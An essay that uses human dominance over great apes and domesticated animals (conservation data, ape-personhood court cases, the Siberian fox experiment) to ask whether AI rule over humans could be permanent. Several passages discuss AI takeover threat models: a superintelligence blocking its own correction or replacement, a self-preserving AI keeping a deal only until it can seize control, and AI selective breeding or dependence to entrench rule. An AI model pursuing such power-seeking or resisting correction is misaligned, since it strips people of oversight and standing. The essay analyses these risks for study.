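# Human dominance over other species as a guide to AI rule over humans

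## The argument from animals to AI

Humans decide whether and how most other large animals live. They choose which forests to clear, which herds to breed and slaughter, and which rare species to protect. Lasting power of this kind is interspecies dominance. Since at least 2014, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it as a model of what might happen to people if machines became much more capable than humans. Most of that writing concerns whether AI systems could take power from humans, but the comparison also bears on whether AI rule over people, if it began, would ever end.

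Empires usually end, some within a lifetime and others after many centuries, and the peoples they ruled often govern themselves afterwards. Someone who thinks of AI systems as a new kind of conqueror therefore has some reason to expect AI rule over humans to end too.

No species that humans brought under their power has taken that power back. People created reserves for gorillas and passed laws against poaching tigers, but people could also end these protections. If humans would be to AI systems what gorillas are to humans, then the fall of empires is the wrong precedent, and AI rule might be permanent.

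### The second species argument

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) writes that although other animals are stronger, humans owe their position to a modest advantage in general intelligence, which grew as each generation built on the work of the last. What happens to gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He argues that if people build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, what happens to humans would depend on it in the same way.

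Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) gave the argument its usual name, the "second species argument". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work.) Ngo argues that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He worries that AI systems will become better than people at both. If the systems do not want to obey, humanity might become only the "second most powerful" species on Earth.

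Together the two versions give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control the fate of other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. People will build AI systems whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans.
3. Those systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own, and the goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. When two parties want incompatible things, the one with superior cognitive abilities gets its way.
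5. Therefore AI systems will take control of humanity's future, and humans will depend on them as gorillas now depend on humans.

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) gives a shorter version that leaves out the premise about goals. In this version, humans lose control as soon as AI replaces them as the "species" with the best cognitive abilities. The omission matters because, in his conclusion, Ngo is least confident that AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. He adds that humans owe their success to a relentless drive to survive as well as to intelligence. An AI system without a comparable drive could presumably be more intelligent than every human and still not take control.

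In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. He calls this the "gorilla problem", and AI Impacts quotes his definition. Butterick's essay on AI risk, *Domination*, reproduces the passage behind the name. In it, Russell says that the ancestors of the gorilla accidentally gave rise to the human lineage some ten million years ago, and he imagines asking gorillas how they feel about it now. He supposes their feelings would be very negative, since their species has no future beyond what humans choose to allow.

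Russell also used apes to answer the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for one being to count as smarter than another. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people but survive "only because we deign to allow it".

The simplest version of the argument has one premise. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) supposes that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it as an intuition pump, which can shift a reader's judgement but doesn't prove anything. In an earlier and longer report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) judges the argument similarly, partly because chimpanzees are far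 more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. His more important reservation is that chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution, whereas people will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI. Bostrom acknowledges the same advantage when he notes that humans make the first move.

The people who made the argument well known don't regard it as a proof, but it remains in use. Russell explains the gorilla problem to a general audience in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, lists six chains of reasoning, from four speakers, that start from a gap in intelligence. According to this reasoning, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit lesser beings, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest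 its power. The study's summary of the chains doesn't mention gorillas, but people usually use gorillas to illustrate the same step from greater intelligence to power that can't be contested.

### Takeover, treatment and permanence

Writers who use the comparison often don't distinguish between three claims: that a more capable species takes power from a less capable one, that it then treats the weaker species badly, and that the weaker species never recovers. For example, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that humans may be "disempowered like animals before us". "Disempowered" covers only the loss of power, but a reader will probably also picture cruelty and permanent loss.

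The powerful can treat the weak badly without malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes someone who has nothing against ants but removes a colony from a front lawn because they want the lawn. But power alone doesn't guarantee bad treatment. Carlsmith uses a separate premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, which roughly means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. He allows that someone could reject this premise if they were optimistic about the future AI systems would create. Humans would still have lost power, perhaps permanently, but much less value would be lost.

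Carlsmith's report divides the case for catastrophe into six premises, none of which is devoted to whether humanity's loss of power would be permanent. The word "permanently" is part of the premise that AI power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith does discuss recovery at an earlier stage, when AI systems have begun to steal money or seize infrastructure and people may still contain them. He also considers a compromise in which humans and misaligned AI systems share power, but doubts that it would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reason to gain more.

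Bostrom argues briefly that an unfriendly superintelligence would stay in power permanently. It would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would get only one chance, and after that "our fate would be sealed". This argument doesn't rely on the comparison with gorillas. It depends on the AI having an incentive to protect its position, and humans have never needed to protect theirs from gorillas.

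AI Impacts quotes a 2015 remark in which Bostrom said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off, but failed because humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. This explanation seems doubtful for chimpanzees, because there is no sign that they ever formed a plan against humanity for humans to anticipate. A weaker party that cannot conceive of reversing its position is in a different situation from one that tries to reverse it and meets a prepared opponent. Humans under AI would at least be able to conceive of it.

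Permanence also distinguishes the comparison with animals from the comparison with empires. Conquered peoples lost power too, and their conquerors often treated them terribly, but many of these peoples regained power, which no animal species has done. The claims about takeover and treatment still support the claim about permanence. AI rule cannot last forever if it never begins, and treatment affects the chances of recovery, since an exterminated group cannot recover.

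### Standing, AI rule and two terms from forecasting

Former colonies regained standing, which gorillas still lack. Standing here means a group's ability to defend its own interests against a dominant party without relying on that party's goodwill. A colony that can force its rulers out through strikes or war has standing, but a gorilla troop that survives because rangers patrol its forest does not. This differs from legal standing, which is the right to bring a case in court. An animal could have that right, exercised through a human lawyer, and still depend entirely on human judges to honour it.

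Standing requires less than supremacy. A small country, for example, may be able to deter an attack by a larger neighbor. Russell's gorilla problem covers both supremacy and autonomy, and Edoardo Campanella writes in the *Taipei Times* that people should care even more about preserving their autonomy than their supremacy. That seems right for the question of permanence, because humans could cease to be the most capable beings on Earth and still have standing. They would be in the gorillas' position only if they lost that standing too.

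AI rule is a condition in which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens to humanity while humans still exist. If AI systems controlled all the farmland and power stations and could stop feeding people whenever they chose, that would be AI rule even if they fed everyone well. If they had killed everyone, it would not be AI rule, because nobody would be left to rule over. AI rule does not require a single AI in charge. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no one person or institution rules the world. The AI systems also don't need to be brilliant. Butterick would define AGI as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans, and expects it to be "brutally stupid".

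A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the one being predicted. To guess whether a new restaurant will survive its first year, for example, a forecaster might look at all the restaurants that opened in the same city the year before. A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. If 30 of 100 such restaurants closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30 per cent.

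### Why the choice of comparison changes the forecast

For AI rule, the outcome to count is that a dominated group regains standing. Among conquered peoples this is common. Among dominated animals it has not happened. A forecaster who is unsure which comparison fits can give a weight *w* to animals and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to conquered peoples. If *a* is the base rate of recovery among animals and *c* the base rate among conquered peoples, then

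probability that humans regain standing = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *c*

If, purely for illustration, the rate is 0 for animals (*a*) and 0.9 for conquered peoples (*c*), a forecaster who puts a weight of 0.2 on animals arrives at 72 per cent, and one who puts 0.8 on animals arrives at 18 per cent. If a historian then persuades the second forecaster that the true rate for conquered peoples is 0.8, the forecast falls from 18 to 16 per cent. The choice of comparison therefore changes the forecast far more than the corrected rate does, by 54 points instead of 2.

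How much weight each comparison deserves depends on why the groups in each class did or did not recover, and on whether the same reasons would hold for people under AI. Counting more cases won't settle that. Conquered peoples could regain standing, for example by copying their rulers' weapons or winning allies among them, because they shared their conquerors' basic abilities. Animals lacked those abilities and had no such means of recovery. The imperial comparison would deserve more weight if people under AI rule could acquire the AI systems' knowledge or exploit conflicts between them, and the animal comparison would if the systems stayed ahead of everything people could learn.

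In an argument about bargaining, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI to an invasive species rather than a predator. Deals between people tend to work when neither party can be sure of winning a fight. Prey can have a similar protection, because a predator that needs its prey would harm itself by hunting it to extinction. But predator and prey occupy different ecological niches, whereas developers design AI systems to do what humans do. A native species that faces a strong invader in its own niche is diminished if it survives at all. Strong imbalances of power between human groups have likewise generally gone badly for the weaker side.

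Animals and conquered peoples both illustrate what an imbalance of power can do, so they are fair support for the treatment claim. But they leave open whether AI rule would be permanent, because the imbalance between human groups could shrink as subjects learned their rulers' methods and rulers grew weak or lost interest. The paper gives a reason to expect the imbalance between AI and humans to grow instead. A self-preserving AI that was still too weak to disempower humans might strike a deal with them, but the deal would probably last only until the AI was capable of a takeover. This reason rests on the AI's incentives, however, and needs defending independently of the comparison with animals.

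### Four questions for each case

The reasons for recovery, or for its absence, differ from one group to another. The same four questions apply to gorillas, cattle, rats and conquered peoples:

1. How did the group lose its standing?
2. What has it recovered since, in numbers, welfare or legal protection?
3. Does that recovery depend on the goodwill of the dominant party, which for animals means humans?
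4. What prevents it from recovering more?

A group may have lost its standing through a war, or by slowly losing land to people who hardly noticed the group was there. Some pests and microbes may never have lost their standing at all.

Population size, welfare and legal protection need to be assessed separately because they can move in opposite directions. A population can grow while its members' lives get worse, and a species can keep declining after a legislature protects it.

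Goodwill is the hardest of these to judge from outside, since a secure group and a lucky one can look alike for a long time. One test is whether the group's gains would survive if the dominant party stopped caring about it or found a profitable use for its land. If they would, the group has some standing; otherwise, it has had a period of good treatment.

A group may fail to recover further because it lacks some ability or because the dominant party is suppressing it. An animal that cannot recover because it has no language is weak evidence about humans, who would still have language under AI rule. A case in which humans detect and defeat an animal's every attempt to recover would be much closer to what Bostrom predicts.

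## Great apes

Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans are the closest living relatives of humans, and few animals have minds more like a human's. All seven species are still at risk of extinction, so this closeness has not kept them safe. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose Red List is the standard record of threatened species, classes two as Endangered and five as Critically Endangered, the last category before extinction in the wild.

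| Species | IUCN category | Approximate wild population |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Endangered | 170,000–300,000 |
| Bonobo | Endangered | at least 15,000–20,000 |
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | 316,000 |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically Endangered | 8,000 |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | 100,000 |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | 11,700 |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | 716 |

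The western gorilla is on the list despite its numbers because the IUCN also considers how fast a species is declining. Most of these figures are rough. In Uganda's Bwindi Impenetrable National Park, for example, the first chimpanzee census was not taken until 2025, when it found 426, according to New Vision's *First census confirms 426 chimpanzees in Bwindi* (2026). The Sumatran and Tapanuli figures are better. For *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans*, Hadi, Siregar and colleagues counted orangutans' sleeping nests along 208 lines through the forest between 2021 and 2023, then estimated the number of animals from how often an orangutan builds a nest and how long a nest lasts.

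### How apes lost control of their fate

For most of history, people could not clear a rainforest, and apes that kept away from people were fairly safe. That changed as farmers, loggers and miners cut the forest down. Hunters shot apes for meat, and traders took infants for zoos, laboratories and private owners. Disease killed many more. Ebola killed an estimated 5,000 gorillas around the Lossi sanctuary in the Republic of Congo in 2002 and 2003.

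Hardly any of this harm came from hostility towards apes as such. In a talk for Big Think, a speaker on AI risk says that humans never conspired against gorillas and "just don't care about them enough". That is broadly right, although many of the killings were deliberate. A farmer who shoots an orangutan is usually trying to protect fruit trees, not to subjugate orangutans.

In their Sumatran survey, Hadi and colleagues found 19.5 per cent fewer orangutans than in 2011, a fall of about 1.8 per cent a year. Forest loss explained 76 per cent of the variation in population change between areas. Some populations shrank by much more than forest loss predicted, probably because people were also killing the animals. Traders almost always have to kill a mother to take her infant for the pet trade. A female may raise only one infant every seven or eight years, so even modest hunting can drive a population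 towards extinction.

Legal protection has not stopped the decline, even though 82 per cent of orangutans across the two species live inside formally protected areas. Indonesia's forestry ministry co-authored the new survey and says it will use the findings, whereas the previous administration had publicly claimed that orangutan numbers were rising (Mongabay, *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%*, 2026).

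The Tapanuli orangutan is the most endangered great ape. Biologists recognised it as a separate species only in 2017, when fewer than 800 were left in three patches of forest. In November 2025 extreme rain set off thousands of landslides there, which may have killed 58 orangutans, about 8 per cent of the species, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Climate change and biodiversity loss collide* (2026). Nobody intended these deaths, but a single storm could do this much damage only because people had already confined the species to so small an area.

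### The mountain gorilla

The mountain gorilla, a subspecies of the eastern gorilla, has recovered better than any other great ape. It lives in the Virunga Massif, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet, and in the forest of Bwindi and neighbouring Sarambwe.

CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018) reports that the number of gorillas counted in the Virungas rose from an all-time low of 242 in 1981 to 480 in 2010 and 604 in the next census. Counts of 324 in 1989 and 380 in 2003 are consistent with this growth. The population grew by roughly 2.7 per cent a year for more than three decades, which is fast for an animal that breeds so slowly. In Bwindi, the count rose from about 300 in 1997 to 400 in 2011 and 459 in 2018. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s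 last remaining population* adds the latest figures for the two forests to reach a world total of 1,063. In November 2018, the IUCN moved the mountain gorilla from Critically Endangered to Endangered.

The Bwindi figures are less reliable than they seem. Survey teams missed many groups on every sweep, so a higher count may partly reflect better searching, according to The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*. The International Gorilla Conservation Programme (IGCP, 2025) launched a new Bwindi census in May 2025. In January 2026, *Incredibly rare mountain gorilla twins born in Virunga* (Bittel, 2026) still put the world population at just over 1,000.

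Conservationists usually credit the rise to guards, vets and tourists. *Uganda’s Gorilla Conservation Efforts Yield Thrilling Population Boom*, an article rather than a study, credits anti-poaching patrols, work with local communities and tourist income. Better evidence comes from the Virungas, where the primatologist Martha Robbins and her colleagues reported in 2011 that gorilla groups accustomed to daily human visitors had grown by about 4 per cent a year over four decades, while the other groups had shrunk slightly. Rangers watched over the visited groups every day, and vets treated gorillas that were caught in snares or fell ill.

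People chose to provide each of these supports and could choose to withdraw them. Rwanda's government made that choice in the late 1960s, when it gave roughly 40 per cent of its gorilla park to farmers. The farmers also had nothing against gorillas. They used the land to grow pyrethrum, a daisy that yields an insecticide.

Tourism gives governments a reason to protect gorillas that doesn't depend on kindness. Rwanda, for example, charges a foreign visitor $1,500 for an hour with a gorilla family. But gorillas have no control over this income. They can't strike for better terms, as workers can, and they can do nothing if tourists stop coming. In June 2020, while the pandemic kept visitors away from Bwindi, a hunter killed Rafiki, the silverback who led one of the park's best-known groups. Rafiki's group depended on a Ugandan court to punish the hunter. A single death can't show what a longer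 collapse in tourism would do.

### The campaign for rights

Some people have tried to give apes protection that depends less on budgets and tourism. In *The Great Ape Project*, Cavalieri and Singer (1993) gathered 34 authors in support of a declaration calling for a "community of equals" of humans, chimpanzees (including bonobos), gorillas and orangutans. Members would have legally enforceable rights to life, protection of individual liberty, and freedom from torture. Under the declaration, human guardians would defend these rights for apes, who could not do so themselves, as guardians do for young children and people with intellectual disabilities.

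Governments have adopted parts of this programme, mainly where doing so required little sacrifice. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act of 1999 bars research, testing and teaching on great apes unless a senior official approves it as being in the interests of the individual ape or its species. Few great apes lived in New Zealand, so the country gave up little. The United States had hundreds of chimpanzees in laboratories, but in 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, concluded that most research on them was unnecessary. In 2015 the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, announced that it would no longer support biomedical research on chimpanzees. The chimpanzees benefited from people's changing moral views, but also from a reduced need for them in research. It is hard to say whether the agency would have made the same decision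 if chimpanzees had still been the only way to develop an important vaccine.

Courts in Argentina went further and considered legal personhood, the recognition by a court or statute that a being can hold rights of its own. In 2015 a Buenos Aires judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled that Sandra, an orangutan in the city's zoo, was a "non-human person" with rights. Sandra moved to a sanctuary in Florida four years later. In 2016 María Alejandra Mauricio, a judge in Mendoza, granted a chimpanzee called Cecilia habeas corpus, the remedy by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil.

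### Apes and elephants in American courts

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has sought the same remedy for chimpanzees and elephants since 2013 but has yet to free an animal this way. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court rejected its petition for five elephants and noted that courts had denied every one of the group's petitions for the same or very similar reasons (Duane Morris, *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons*, 2025). Justice Maria Berkenkotter explained that the decision depended on whether an elephant is a "person" under the habeas corpus statute, not on how the judges regarded elephants (Smithsonian Magazine, *Elephants Aren’t People and Can’t Sue to Leave a Zoo*).

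The fullest recent statement of the courts' reasons comes from Michigan, where the group petitioned for seven chimpanzees at the DeYoung Family Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) wrote for a unanimous panel of the state's Court of Appeals that persons under the common law are human beings or bodies that humans create, such as companies, and that captive animals are property. He reasoned that an exception for intelligent animals would have no natural stopping point. He also argued that personhood involves a capacity to give up some natural liberty and accept the community's laws in return, and that chimpanzees are not members of the political community because they cannot make that exchange. He cited New York's highest court, which used a similar argument about duties in 2022 when it refused to release an elephant called Happy.

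The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 17 July 2026. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), objecting that the argument about duties would also exclude humans who are too young or too ill to accept any. She questioned the panel's use of the jurist William Blackstone's idea of "dominion" over animals, and noted that the federal government had used the same concept to justify the conquest of Native American nations. The Nonhuman Rights Project's lawyer told Michigan Public that such dissents were helping the group chart a legal path (*MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*, 2026). In August the group asked the court to reconsider (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2026).

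A Pennsylvania case briefly looked more promising. In January 2026 Judge Mary McGinley issued a habeas corpus order, the state's first for nonhuman animals according to Holt's *Judge Issues Pennsylvania’s First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals* (2026). It would have required the Pittsburgh Zoo to justify keeping its elephants, but only if the zoo's motion to dismiss the case failed. Allegheny County Court of Common Pleas' *Order of Court* (2026) dismissed the case on 12 February. According to Species Unite's *Pittsburgh Zoo elephant case will head to Pennsylvania Superior Court*, McGinley reasoned that elephants are magnificent but are not "persons" under the law. The Nonhuman Rights Project appealed, filing its *Brief of the Appellant* (2026) in July.

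The highest court still considering the question is the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 9 November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who have spent decades at the Honolulu Zoo. Lower courts had ruled that habeas corpus is only for people. Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" and a flood of petitions, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Her colleague Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien could seek release if humans held it captive, according to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*, which cites the *New York Times*. His question separates being intelligent from being human more clearly than any ape or elephant case does, because a judge can always doubt that an ape or elephant is intelligent enough.

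Even a victory would win only a hearing on whether the elephants should move to a sanctuary, according to Angarone's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (2026). A captor can also act before a court rules. In 2025 the group rushed to file a petition for Billy and Tina, the last two elephants at the Los Angeles Zoo. By the next morning the zoo had announced their arrival in Tulsa, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026).

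### Rights as standing, or as a sign of dependence

A supporter of these cases could, with some justification, describe legal rights as a partial return of standing. Once Mauricio had ruled, the Mendoza zoo had to give Cecilia up, whatever its managers felt about her. A court-enforced right protects an ape even from an owner with no goodwill. It is also harder to reverse than a donor's enthusiasm, because a judge or legislature has to change the law in public.

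But the dominant party in Cecilia's case is humanity, not the zoo, and her right still depends on human judges. The equivalent under AI rule would be an AI court ordering another AI system to release a human prisoner. The prisoner would be much better off, but humans would have no more power.

The opposite reading is that ape rights confirm dependence, because apes neither asked for them nor can enforce them. At least one ape may have asked to be freed, though. In her dissent, Welch retells the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee in a biomedical laboratory who had learned some American Sign Language. When a researcher, Mark Bodamer, asked for his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT" and crouched by the cage door. Bodamer signed back that he couldn't. This is one man's recollection, which reached the court through the side that wanted chimpanzees released, and scientists have long disputed how far signing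 apes understand their signs as words. Asking to be let out is also very different from asking for a right. Still, if Bodamer understood him correctly, Bruno's request to a sympathetic human did not get him out of his cage. People under AI rule could ask far more eloquently, but the ability to ask would not by itself give them standing.

Apes' inability to enforce rights is more serious. Supporters of ape rights reply that infants can't enforce their rights either, which seems a strong argument about who deserves rights. But it doesn't show that apes have standing, because infants have none. Infants also have support that apes lack, because every judge was once an infant and most adults love one at some point.

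Cavalieri and Singer concede that apes, unlike some oppressed groups, are "unable to fight for themselves". They answer that other oppressed humans were just as powerless and won because outsiders took up their cause. Even if that is right, humans freed by others can afterwards vote, sue, publish and arm themselves, so they may acquire standing even if they had none when the campaign began. But a freed ape goes to a sanctuary, where people feed and confine it. In its answer to the request for reconsideration, DeYoung Family Zoo (2026) called the relief "entirely illusory" because its chimpanzees could never return to their natural environment. The zoo has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Nonhuman Rights Project isn't asking for their return to the wild either.

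Wild apes don't need a sanctuary, but like captive apes, they can't use freedom to gain standing with humans. The speaker for Big Think suggests that gorillas could save their species only by ganging up on humans, which they can't do. Experiments that compare apes with children may help explain why. Slow breeding, disease, hunting and the loss of land limit ape populations, and people can ease most of these if they want to. Apes are weak evidence about humans under AI rule because they cannot organise and nobody has to suppress them.

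## Domesticated animals

Great apes declined as people took over their forests, while cattle, pigs, chickens, dogs and horses multiplied, and people took them almost everywhere humans live. A forecaster who looked only at their numbers might conclude that human rule had been good for these animals.

| Animal | Domesticated (years ago) | Wild ancestor | Alive now | Slaughtered each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
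| Cattle | 10,500 | Aurochs, extinct since 1627 | 1.5 billion | 300 million |
| Pig | 10,000 | Wild boar, still common | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Chicken | 3,500 | Red junglefowl, still wild in Asia | 27 billion | 75 billion |
| Horse | 4,200 | Wild horse, extinct apart from a close relative | 60 million | 5 million |
| Dog | at least 15,000 | A population of grey wolves | over 700 million | no reliable count |

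The figures for farm animals are approximate and come from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization. More chickens die each year than are alive at any one time because farmers kill most of them at about six weeks old.

### How people domesticate an animal

Taming changes one animal during its life, whereas domestication changes a population over generations. A trained elephant is tame, but its calves are born no tamer than wild ones. Domestication takes roughly four steps, though their order has varied and probably nobody planned the whole process at the start.

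Herders first control their animals' movement. By penning cattle, they decide where the cattle graze and keep them from joining wild herds. Control of food follows, since penned animals eat what their keeper brings and may starve without it. With dogs, control of food probably came before control of movement, because the first wolves to scavenge around human camps could leave whenever they liked.

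Controlling breeding is harder. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that Canadian fur traders repeatedly tried and failed to breed wild foxes in the nineteenth century. Most captive foxes would not mate, and females often ate their young. Two farmers on Prince Edward Island, Robert Oulton and Charles Dalton, succeeded in the 1880s after building large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. Once animals breed in captivity, their owner can choose the parents, usually by castrating or killing most of the males.

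The fourth step, selection for tameness, can begin by accident. A farmer who slaughters the most dangerous bull first leaves calmer bulls to father the next calves. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*, a study of gene activity in foxes, states that early domestication commonly involves strong selection for weak defensive behaviour and low aggression.

### The Siberian fox experiment

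In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev set out to repeat only the fourth step. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment with him and continued it after he died in 1985. They started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred them only for tameness (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*).

An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food while trying to stroke and handle it. When a fox was seven or eight months old, the team assigned it to a class. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes tolerated handling but were not friendly, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. By the 1990s the team was breeding from no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The team did not train the foxes, and most spent their lives in cages with only brief human contact,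 so that any change in temperament would come from their genes.

A fox called Ember was wagging his tail by the fourth generation, according to Undark. In the sixth generation, the team had to add a class above Class I for pups that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters' hands. These "elite" foxes made up 2 per cent of that generation, as Trut recalls in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Their share reached 18 per cent in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. By 1985 the tame line varied little in behaviour, according to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*.

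*The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) reports that by the fifteenth generation the foxes' stress hormone levels had also fallen to about half those of wild foxes. Ordinary pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but Trut found that the selected pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to form bonds with people. To check that genes were responsible, the team gave newborn pups to foster mothers and transplanted embryos between tame and aggressive females. They estimated that genes explained about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter.

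Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, like many dogs. Belyaev took this as evidence that selection for tameness alone produces the "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that many domesticated species supposedly share. Lord and colleagues dispute this. The Russian fur industry had imported its foxes from eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding them since the 1880s, and photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes. White patches and floppy ears also appeared in Canada, decades before the experiment. In such a small breeding population, chance alone could have made other traits more common.

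According to Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*, Trut rejects the criticism but accepts that a minority of the farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive to begin with. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the criticism of the foxes' origins but objects that the critics' test for a domestication trait was too strict. Other biologists think the syndrome is real but attribute it to disrupted reproduction instead of tameness.

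The dispute about ears and tails matters little for the question of permanence, because both sides agree that selection produced a heritable change in the foxes' behaviour. The criticism does undermine a popular summary of the experiment, that people can turn wild foxes into pets in ten years. Canadian and Russian farmers had already partly domesticated the foxes over about 70 years, and starting with wild animals is much harder. When Trut's team caught 50 wild otters, only eight contributed to the next generation.

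### Whether domestication makes animals less intelligent

The evidence that domestication shrinks mammals' brains is less clear than it once was. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s reported that domesticated mammals have much smaller brains than their wild relatives, up to 40 per cent smaller in pigs. If domestication did shrink their brains, human rule would have weakened animals' minds as well as their will to resist.

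Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, scanned 92 adult skulls of wild boars and pigs. They found an 18 per cent reduction in the pigs' brain size, but the difference was not statistically significant when they compared wild boars with each group of mainland farm pigs separately. Captivity alone didn't shrink the brain. Wild-born boars raised in pens had slightly larger brains than hunted ones, perhaps because they ate better.

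The reduction in dogs may be greater. Cucchi, Elleboudt and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, compared 207 modern and prehistoric wolves and dogs. By about 5,000 years ago, dogs in western Europe had brains 32 to 46 per cent smaller than those of wolves, according to The Jerusalem Post. But these dogs also had smaller bodies. Lord and colleagues warn that modern wolves may be the wrong comparison, because dogs may descend from a smaller extinct wolf. They also note that Belyaev's tame foxes show no reduction, so an animal can evidently lose much of its fear of people without losing brain volume.

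Brain size is a crude measure of what an animal can do. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review of fur farming, concludes that domestication has changed animals' cognitive abilities only marginally, and that it mostly changes how readily an animal does something rather than what it is motivated to do. Hens still want to perch and dust-bathe, and sows still want to build nests. Red junglefowl bred for reduced fear of humans became calmer but wanted to perch and dust-bathe as much as before.

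### Breeding out resistance

The foxes suggest that rule could be made permanent through breeding, a method with no real counterpart in the history of empires. After a government crushes a revolt, the survivors or their children may revolt again. Breeding changes the descendants themselves, and after enough generations the ruler hardly needs force because the ruled no longer want to fight or run away. Several of Trut's tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all of them came back.

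Selective breeding could undo the foxes' tameness. Belyaev's institute also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression. But the institute chose the mates in both lines, so a reversal depended on the same people who had made the foxes tame.

Selection for tameness only partly explains human power over cattle. People never domesticated zebras, which are quick to bite and kick, yet zebras have no more standing than horses do. An aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, could kill a hunter but could not stop farmers from clearing its forests. Tameness makes animals cheaper and safer to keep, but they would be powerless even if they were wild. Selection could matter much more for humans under AI rule, because they would at first be able to organise and resist, and it could remove their inclination to do so.

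Breeding humans this way would be slow, however. Foxes breed at one year old, so ten generations took about a decade. Ten human generations take about 250 years, and the 35 generations behind Trut's foxes would take almost 900, longer than many empires have lasted. AI systems might shorten the process by selecting or editing embryos, but they would need close control of human reproduction to do either. Breeding could therefore make AI rule permanent after it had already lasted for centuries, but it couldn't explain how that rule survived its first hundred years.

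The first two steps work much faster. People who lived where AI systems told them to and ate what automated farms supplied would become dependent within a lifetime, with no change to their genes. They would presumably still want freedom, as caged hens still want to dust-bathe.

### Numbers without standing

The best measurements of livestock's success come from Ron Milo's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, which estimates the total mass of living things. In a 2018 paper, Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Milo put livestock at about 0.1 billion tonnes of carbon, humans at 0.06 billion and all wild mammals at 0.007 billion. The group's fuller count for 2023, which used body weight instead of carbon, put livestock at about 630 million tonnes, 30 times as much as all wild land mammals. Our World in Data calculates from that year's estimates that livestock and pets make up 59 per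 cent of all mammal biomass, humans 36 per cent and wild mammals 5 per cent. Cattle alone account for 38 per cent, slightly more than humans.

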